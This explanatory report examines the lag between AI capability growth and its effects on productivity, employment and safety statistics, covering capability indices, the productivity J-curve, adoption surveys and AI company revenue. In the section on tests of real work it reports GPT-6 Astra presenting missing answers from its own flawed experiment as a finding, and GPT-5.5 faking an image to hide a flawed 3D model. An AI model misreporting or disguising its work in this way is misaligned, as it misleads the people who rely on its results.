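# How long AI progress takes to show in economic and safety data

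## The measures, and the kinds of delay between them

Since 2023, AI systems have improved quickly on most of the tests researchers use. Statistics on productivity, employment and harm have moved less, or later, or not at all. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what this gap means and how long it will last. This matters to those who act on the statistics, such as central banks, labour ministries and safety regulators, because a statistic that hasn't changed can mean either that AI is having no effect or that the effect is still to come.

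### From compute to consequences

The sequence starts with compute, the arithmetic that chips perform to train and run AI models. Researchers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. More compute, together with better algorithms and data, raises capability, meaning what a model can do. A developer then releases the model, people and firms adopt it, and some of them change how they work. After that, output and jobs can change, or harm can follow. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a research note for the US Federal Reserve, lists its indicators in much the same order: capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption, then productivity and labour. Economists often describe this sequence for general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, spread widely, keep improving and lead to further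 inventions.

Time can pass at every step. Developers do not release everything they build, so the date a capability exists differs from the date the public can use it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. On his account, someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump, but Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument untenable. This is a commentator's reading of another body's report, but it is hard to dispute that outsiders usually date a capability from its release, which is too late for judging what a developer could already do.

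Adoption then depends on cost. Soto and colleagues separate the price of running the model, which is fairly easy to observe, from the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which is often large and which nobody measures well. A test score can therefore show that a task is technically feasible, but not whether a firm would profit from handing it over.

A firm that pays for AI may still find that its work changes little. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the study. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. Where a model does speed up a task, delays in later steps can cancel the gain. A programmer who writes code 10% faster does not make the firm 10%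 more productive if the code then waits for review.

Harm can appear sooner, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a firm first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter of 8 July, reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and interpreted it as a sign that AI was finding such flaws at scale. Disclosures are not harms in themselves and often lead to repairs, but they are events outside the laboratory, and the spike came within months of the model's arrival.

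### Measures of capability

Different ways of measuring compute give different growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the organisation's publications, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold. Spending is another measure. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

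The capability index used here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and the index lets researchers compare models across longer periods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. In outline, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

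$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score about 50%. The fitting procedure estimates all of these numbers together from the table of results. It uses no information about dates or compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out. So when the index rises steadily over time, the steadiness comes from the test results and not from an assumption in the model.

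Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new results. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including that a developer can train a model to do well on well-known tests.

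In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 in March 2023. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older type of model. These rates are much more certain than the ranking of models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record before Fable 5, scored less than one point lower, well within the uncertainty of both scores. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top places, and Epoch had moved the index to a new statistical method.

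METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean the model works for two hours or can replace a person for that long.

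Soto and colleagues describe the horizon as doubling every several months as of mid-2026, but successive doublings are not necessarily equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

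When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months. The relationship may not hold for long, or it may become hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

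### Measures of outcome

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Soto and colleagues calculate its growth for each group of industries as

$$\Delta \ln(\text{real value added}) - \Delta \ln(\text{average weekly hours} \times \text{employment}),$$

where value added is what an industry produces minus what it buys in from others, and $\Delta \ln$ is approximately a percentage change.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain. In the standard accounting,

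$$\Delta \ln(Y/H) = s\,\Delta \ln(K/H) + \Delta \ln(\text{TFP}),$$

with $Y$ for output, $H$ for hours, $K$ for capital and $s$ for capital's share of income. Suppose that $s$ is one third and that firms install 3% more equipment per hour of work. Labour productivity then rises by 1% even if nobody has found a better way of doing anything, and TFP stays where it was. The distinction matters during a boom in data-centre construction, since AI could raise labour productivity through the sheer quantity of new machines, through better use of labour and machines together, or both.

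Employment figures count people in work, and are often more informative when statisticians break them down by age or occupation. Safety data include counts of incidents, which are recorded cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They also include dangerous-capability tests, in which evaluators check whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. These tests belong near the capability end of the chain, though people often cite them as evidence of risk in the world. A model can pass one long before anyone misuses it, or without anyone ever doing so.

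These series appear at very different intervals. The economic ones below are for the United States.

| Series | What it records | How often it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau survey of AI use | Share of firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Every two weeks |
| Data-centre construction | Value of building work done | Monthly |
| Employment and unemployment | People in work or looking for it | Monthly |
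| Investment in computers | Business spending on servers and other machines | Quarterly |
| Labour productivity | Output per hour | Quarterly |
| TFP | Output growth that labour and capital leave unexplained | Annually, in the main official series |
| AI incident counts | Reported harms and near misses | Irregularly, as reports come in |
| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model can do under test | Irregularly, often with a new model |

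Generally, the closer a series is to measuring the final economic effect, the less often it is published. Three years of data give about 78 readings of the adoption survey, 12 of labour productivity and 3 of TFP. Dissatisfaction with this has led to new projects such as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which began in June on the premise that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of its economic consequences.

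### Transmission lag and recognition lag

Two lags can delay when an effect appears in the data. The transmission lag is the time between a change in capability or compute and its effect on an outcome in the world. The recognition lag is the time between that effect and when the data reliably show it.

The recent history of the capability index shows the difference between transmission and recognition delays. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If the new method is the cause and the index is the outcome, there was no transmission delay, because o1-mini scored higher than any earlier model on the day it came out. Recognising that the trend had changed took much longer. At the end of 2024 only two reasoning models had set a record on the index, too few to establish a trend. By the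 end of March 2026 eleven had. In April 2026, 19 months after the release, Epoch published a report with evidence that progress had accelerated. The delay arose because analysts needed more models to tell a steeper trend from a chance jump, not because they were waiting for a statistical agency.

An economic effect can have the opposite profile, with transmission making up nearly all of the delay. For example, a firm might buy an AI system in 2026, spend three years redesigning its work around the system, and produce more from 2029. Its extra output might then enter the national accounts within a few months.

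In 2028, the productivity figures would be flat if most firms were like this one. They would also be flat if output had already risen but the statistics had missed it. Better statistics would shorten the delay only in the second case. Records of harm also have a reporting delay, the time between an incident and its entry in a database or its public disclosure.

### Where the clock starts and stops

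A statement such as "AI takes ten years to affect productivity" means little without a start date and an end point. Three start dates are common. The first is 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Counting from then measures the time from invention to effect. Counting from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, measures the time since the public could use the technology. Counting from 2025, when agents came into wide use, makes sense for someone who thinks large effects had to wait for systems that could carry out whole tasks.

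The end point can be the first detectable trace of an effect, the date by which half of it has arrived, or the date by which all of it has. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI's effect on productivity first becomes detectable in 2027, is half complete in 2031 and is complete in 2038. The delay in years is then:

| Start date | First trace (2027) | Half the effect (2031) | Full effect (2038) |
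| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 2017 | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Agents, 2025 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

One writer could call the delay two years and another could call it twenty-one, and they would agree about everything that happened.

The start date is still hard to choose when it is based on capability data. After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, no model beat its score on the index for more than eleven months, so a delay measured from that date includes almost a year in which the best public model barely improved. Estimates of when progress later accelerated also differ. Epoch's analysis of reasoning models puts the change at September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

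"Full effect" is also hard to define while AI capability is still rising. Each improvement has its own effects, and those of an early model may still be arriving when those of a later one begin. Strictly, a delay is the time between one particular change in capability and its effects. Economists therefore often describe a delay by lag weights, which are the shares of the effect that arrive after each period, and by the mean lag, which is the average delay weighted by those shares.

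### Three views of the economic delay

Those who expect a long delay argue that firms must reorganise their work before a general-purpose technology pays off, and that measured gains from earlier ones came years after the investment. Those who expect a short delay answer that AI spreads through computers and networks people already have, and is getting cheaper unusually fast (13-fold in a year, by Epoch AI's estimate). Others think that part of the effect is already here but is missing from official statistics or will appear in them late.

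Much of the argument is about what the data show. Soto and colleagues find that US figures up to mid-2026 fit a phase of building and investment, with limited signs of broad change in output or jobs. People also disagree about whether the delay seen with an earlier technology, or with AI itself a few years ago, predicts the next delay. Agreement on either question does not settle the other. Two economists can agree that productivity has not yet responded to AI, while one expects the response next year and the other expects it in the 2040s.

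## The case for a long delay: earlier technologies and reorganised work

On the long-delay view, a motor, a computer or an AI model can bring small savings at once, but the large gains come only after a firm has reorganised its work around the technology. Reorganising takes years and can cost more than the technology itself. Electric power and computers both followed this course, and several signs suggest that AI is following it too.

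### The electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that the slow productivity growth that had coincided with major inventions in microelectronics and communications had a precedent in electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, which retells David's argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

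The delay came from how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the shaft, even if another position suited the order of work better, and builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short. If a shaft needed repair, every machine on it stopped. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor, or a few, and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little beyond some savings in fuel.

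The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But getting all these benefits required a new or rebuilt factory, and it was often cheaper to keep the old one while it still worked. David dates the resulting rise in US manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations. By then, electric motors supplied slightly more than half of the power for factory machinery.

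### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981, and firms in most industries were spending much more on information technology, yet productivity growth had slowed. US labour productivity growth did not pick up until around 1995, when it roughly doubled and then stayed high for about ten years.

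*Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research in which Elsie Peng, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, gives three reasons for the delay. Semiconductors and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Many uses of computers, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people had joined. Most importantly, firms had to reorganise, and they did not start spending heavily on this until the mid-1990s. The industries that eventually gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

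Peng's regressions across industries show a slight drag on productivity for four years, then statistically significant gains only after eight years, which peak in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's in 1981, the gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034. However, the same timetable puts the peak for PCs in 1993, before national productivity growth accelerated. Firms kept increasing their investment in computers, so the timetable for one round of investment doesn't show when the effect on the whole economy will appear. If investment in AI also keeps growing, its main effect could come later than 2034.

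### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turns this history into a model centred on intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and customers who have learned to order online. A firm pays for these and profits from them for years, but many never appear as assets on its balance sheet or as investment in the national accounts.

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology first takes people and equipment away from producing goods and uses them to build intangible capital, such as new procedures. Statisticians record the same inputs and fewer goods, so measured productivity falls short of true productivity. Later, when the new procedures begin to raise output, statisticians record more goods from the same measured inputs, and productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. Plotted over time, the error dips and then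 rises, roughly like the letter J.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this error can be. A firm has 100 employees, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. In years 1 and 2, it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Suppose each year's redesign work is worth the $1 million it costs and adds $200,000 to output in every later year.

| Year | Employees on redesign | Goods produced | Goods plus redesign work | Measured output per employee |
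| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2m | $10.2m | $92,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $10.4m | $10.4m | $104,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1 and rises by 13% in year 3. If the redesign work counts as output, productivity never falls, and it grows by about 2% in each of years 2 and 3. An economist who studied the firm in year 2 would conclude that AI had made it less productive. The final gain of 4% is a return on $2 million of investment, so in complete accounts it would count as a contribution from capital, and TFP would not change.

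For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in TFP growth as

$$g^{*}-g=\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{z_j}-1\right)\frac{z_jI_j}{Y}\,\big(g_{I_j}-g_K\big),$$

where $g^{*}$ is true TFP growth and $g$ the measured figure. For each type of equipment $j$, $z_j$ is its price and $\lambda_j$ its value once installed, including the unmeasured work that goes with it. $I_j$ is the amount firms buy, $Y$ is output, $g_{I_j}$ is the growth of that investment and $g_K$ the growth of the capital stock.

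Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every dollar of AI equipment comes with two dollars of unmeasured work, so that $\lambda/z$ is 3. Firms spend 1% of output on the equipment, and this spending grows by 40% a year while the stock of equipment grows by 15%. The official figure then understates TFP growth by $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.25$, or half a percentage point. Years later, the spending has reached 3% of output but grows by only 5% a year, while the stock still grows by 15%. The official figure then overstates TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. Once spending on equipment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms still spend heavily on reorganisation.

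To estimate $\lambda/z$, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the stock-market value of US companies with the assets on their books. When investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, they treat the excess as intangible capital. Each dollar of accumulated research and development, for example, was associated with roughly $1.90 to $3 of market value, depending on the specification. In a revised version, they find that TFP adjusted for intangibles was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the gap than hardware.

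The gap was still widening between those dates, so official figures were, on balance, still understating growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. More than thirty years after the PC, the late overshoot had not yet closed the gap, which supports the case for a long delay. But the estimate depends on share prices being right. If investors were too optimistic about technology companies, the model would count the overvaluation as intangible capital. Applying the method to AI companies now would raise the same problem.

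In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that for AI to explain the whole slowdown in US growth after 2010, firms would have had to forgo about $107 billion of output a year. Companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so each measured dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured spending. They considered that ratio plausible for 2017 but thought AI investment in earlier years had been too small to matter much. In their revised version, they describe AI's effect on measured productivity as small but growing.

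The J-curve attributes the lag partly to real delay and partly to measurement error. Reorganisation takes time, and while it lasts firms produce less of the output that official figures count, while the value of what they are building goes unrecorded. Someone who accepts the model can therefore believe that AI is already creating a good deal of value and still expect official productivity figures to stay flat for years.

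### Spending on reorganisation now

If reorganisation was the main bottleneck for computers, how much firms are spending on it now is an early indication of how long AI's effects will take to appear. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman estimates that each dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary spending on software, data systems and organisational change. In the bank's comparison, investment in AI hardware is rising faster than investment in computers and telecoms did at the same stage, but spending on reorganising work seems to be growing more slowly than in the 1990s, which could mean a long delay.

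Goldman accepts that official statistics may miss some of this spending. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible investment in 2026. The J-curve model assumes that most reorganisation goes unmeasured, so a low reading is weak evidence that firms are doing little of it. The comparison with hardware is also less informative than it was in the 1980s, when the firm that bought the computers was the one that had to reorganise. Today a few large companies build data centres ahead of demand and rent out the capacity. Hardware spending can therefore outpace reorganisation even if no firm has bought machines that it can't yet use.

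Interviews with executives fit Goldman's reading better than a boom in reorganisation. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner for heads of personnel where one participant spoke of inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what it had bought. Brian Elliott, who works at the consulting firm that hosted the dinner, told Peck that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing cites organisations' natural resistance to change as an obstacle to growth. Consultants benefit from saying that every company needs a transformation, but Anthropic would presumably prefer to tell investors that customers were changing quickly.

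Some employees also resist AI. In an April survey of 2,400 knowledge workers that Lichtenberg cites, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The figure is rough, because the firms behind the survey sell AI or advise on it, and respondents can interpret "sabotage" loosely. Fear of losing their jobs could still lead workers to make reorganisation slower than it was with computers.

### Reliability and safety

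The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different obstacle in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish inventing methods, such as language models, from building products, such as a code editor with AI in it. Diffusion comes after both, as people try the products and then slowly adapt their work to them. Even if researchers invent methods very quickly, people may not adapt any faster.

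In a talk of the same title, Narayanan stressed how far models are from products. A test score usually records whether a model can do a task, but a buyer needs it to do the task nearly every time. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports. The figure is OpenAI's own, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A system that was right 91% of the time on every question, with independent errors, would get about the same result. An employer who cannot tell which answers are wrong has to check them all, which can use up much of the time saved.

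Safety requirements add more delay where an error could injure people or cost them a lot of money. Developers of self-driving cars, the usual example, had to put small numbers of cars on real roads and show that they were safe before expanding, and faster computers could shorten only part of that process. Courts and regulators can also cause delay without banning anything. Rob Hornby, joint chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that think they might be liable for an AI agent's actions are stopping the activity. Banks, for instance, worry about an agent that uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want.

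These limits apply unevenly. A hospital has good reason to wait for proof, but a marketing department can tolerate a bad draft. Software engineering has already changed a good deal, partly because programmers can test code before they use it. The argument therefore supports slow change on average more than slow change everywhere, and the average depends heavily on how much of the economy is like a hospital. Narayanan goes further, saying in remarks reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not be an exception to the slow pace. That follows if the delay comes from people changing how they work and learning new skills, but not if much better models would need less checking or could do much of the reorganising themselves.

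### Tests on real work

If AI systems often fail at whole jobs, some of the apparent delay may not be a delay, because firms can't profit from a capability that models don't yet have, even when benchmark scores are high. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and in Hong's November 2026 round, no model met the standard for an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of a test that gives AI models tasks Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Epoch describes that round's 11 tasks as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models have to find the context they need and use the same kinds of tools as a person would. Evaluators mark the work against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and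 GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A score of 65% still meant failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work. The models may also have been less than two-thirds of the way to success, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the set-up would have believed a false result. The models generally did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that required judgement.

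Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch set the standard itself. But larger tests also show that whole jobs are much harder for AI than benchmark questions. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On another test, where the relevant facts must be found among thousands of emails, transcripts and data files, the same model met every requirement in only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

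Automated marking can hide this weakness. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of human ones, the AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws.

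These results explain a flat productivity series well, but they give less support to the view that the delay will be long. Less than eight months earlier, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had been 2.5%. Epoch also had to drop a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work, so they began using AI for it soon after the models were good enough. Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, so it probably adopts faster than most, and making a chart requires no reorganisation. Still, if models have been failing because they weren't good enough, we can learn little from the years since 2022 about how long firms take to adopt a model that is.

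### How much the history can prove

The historical argument rests on few cases. Besides electricity and computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the British industrial revolution, when wages stagnated for about half a century while industry advanced. Productivity gains took roughly forty years to appear with electricity and fifteen with computers. Three delays, one of them for wages rather than productivity, are too few to give a reliable average. The later delays are shorter, but finding out whether adoption lags have fallen in general would require data on many more technologies.

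The cases were also chosen with hindsight. Historians study steam, electricity and computers because these eventually transformed the economy, and David picked electricity because its slow start resembled the puzzle of 1990. Choosing cases this way tends to leave out technologies that raised productivity at once and those that never did. The history can therefore show that a large effect may follow a flat productivity series, but not how often it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves mention the alternative explanation that the promise of current technology is unfounded.

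Another possible explanation for the small effect of computers in 1987 is that firms did not yet own many of them. If 1% of national income comes from computers, a 20% increase in the stock of computers adds only 0.2 percentage points to output growth, however well firms have organised their work. The high prices of the 1980s, which Peng also mentions, fit this explanation. AI hardware spending is growing faster than computer spending did at the same stage, so if quantity was the main constraint, the effect of AI should appear sooner.

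*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because both an ordinary technology and an extraordinary one whose early versions were not very useful would start slowly. David did not claim that every technology would follow electricity's timetable either. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of his argument, he stressed that the move from one technological system to the next is contingent and path-dependent.

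Goldman found that the industries that spent most on redesigning work gained most from computers. This is better evidence than the three dates, because it compares many industries that had the same technology at the same time. Managers may have spent more on redesign where they could already see that computers would be profitable, which would exaggerate the effect of the spending. But economists can test on AI whether spending on redesign increases the gains, without waiting for another general-purpose technology.

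## The case for a short delay: fast adoption and revenue

People who expect a short delay think AI's ease of adoption outweighs the historical precedents, because much of what slowed earlier technologies was equipment that users had to buy, install and learn to operate. Factory owners, for example, usually had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors. People can use AI in a browser, on computers, phones and networks they already have, and can instruct it in ordinary language. When a developer puts a better model behind an existing service, customers get the improvement without replacing anything.

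AI may also help with its own deployment. Much of the work of deploying a model in a firm is writing software to connect it to the firm's records and tools, and AI models now write software. They can also draft new procedures and training material. If this help is substantial, reorganisation will take less work as capability rises, and the delays of 1900 or 1985 are a poor guide to how long AI will take. But a model can't decide who is liable for a mistake or make a department give up its routines.

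### Workers and households

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports on a survey designed to compare AI with earlier technologies. In 1984 the US government's main household survey began asking people whether they used a computer for their job. The researchers asked an online panel of more than 10,000 adults aged 18 to 64 nearly the same question about generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video). They ran the survey in August and November 2024 and weighted the answers to match the US population.

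Two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of employed people used generative AI for work. Three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25% had used a computer for work. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. About 40% of adults used AI either at work or outside it, compared with 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the 40% figure for late 2024 to 45% and concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC at work as well as outside it.

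These comparisons depend on the start dates, which Bick and colleagues chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They count the PC's spread from 1981. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale, would make the PC's spread look slower and AI's look faster by comparison.

The comparison with the PC also shows that adoption at this pace does not guarantee an early effect. A quarter of American workers already used computers in 1984, about eleven years before national productivity growth picked up. Bick and colleagues point out that AI's low cost lets it spread faster but makes each act of adoption weaker evidence of a benefit. A firm that bought an expensive computer in 1984 presumably expected a lot from it, whereas a worker may open a free chatbot to save five minutes.

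Adoption has kept rising since. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series from the same team, shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in late 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a monitor that collects several surveys, includes a Gallup series that is also rising, but use at work has fallen in another series by Hartley and colleagues.

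### Why firms report less use than workers

The Census Bureau's survey of firms gives much lower numbers. In U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI in the period from December 2025 to May 2026. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, set three surveys from late 2025 side by side:

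| Survey | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Bick and colleagues, November 2025 | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives, November 2025 | Share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

Allen attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. For example, an economy might have 99 firms with five employees each and one with 505. If the large firm and ten of the small ones use AI, then 11% of firms use it, but 56% of employees work at a firm that does. If three in five of those employees use AI themselves, a survey of workers will find that 33% use it.

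This cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a more detailed round of the same firm survey, weighting by employment raised the share only from 18% to 32%, far short of the executives' 78%. In the same survey, firms that said their workers used AI in any tasks employed 41% of the workforce. But 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used AI, and both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses it. More likely, some of the people who answer for firms don't know what their colleagues are doing, or don't think it worth reporting. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to claim that their firm uses AI.

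The worker survey is useful for estimating how many people could be working differently. The firm survey is a better guide to how many businesses have made AI part of their operations, which is the step that took so long with electricity. It also shows growth, though at a lower level. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The share in July was 21.7%, according to an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). If firms can predict their own adoption this well, their longer forecasts deserve some attention. The senior executives in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab monitor expect only a net 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years.

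### What customers pay

Revenue has grown far faster than the number of users. AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12. This formula comes from an unnamed source in Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). A run rate based on one month overstates the year's revenue if that month was unusually good.

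Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing made it possible to check such claims. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and the second-quarter figure comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Willison collected Anthropic's run-rate announcements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives OpenAI's run rate.

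| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Filing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company announcement |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | Filing, by subtraction |
| Anthropic, run rate in early April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Company announcement |
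| Anthropic, run rate in May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company announcement |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Company report |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Unnamed source on an investor call |
| OpenAI, run rate at end of September and of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

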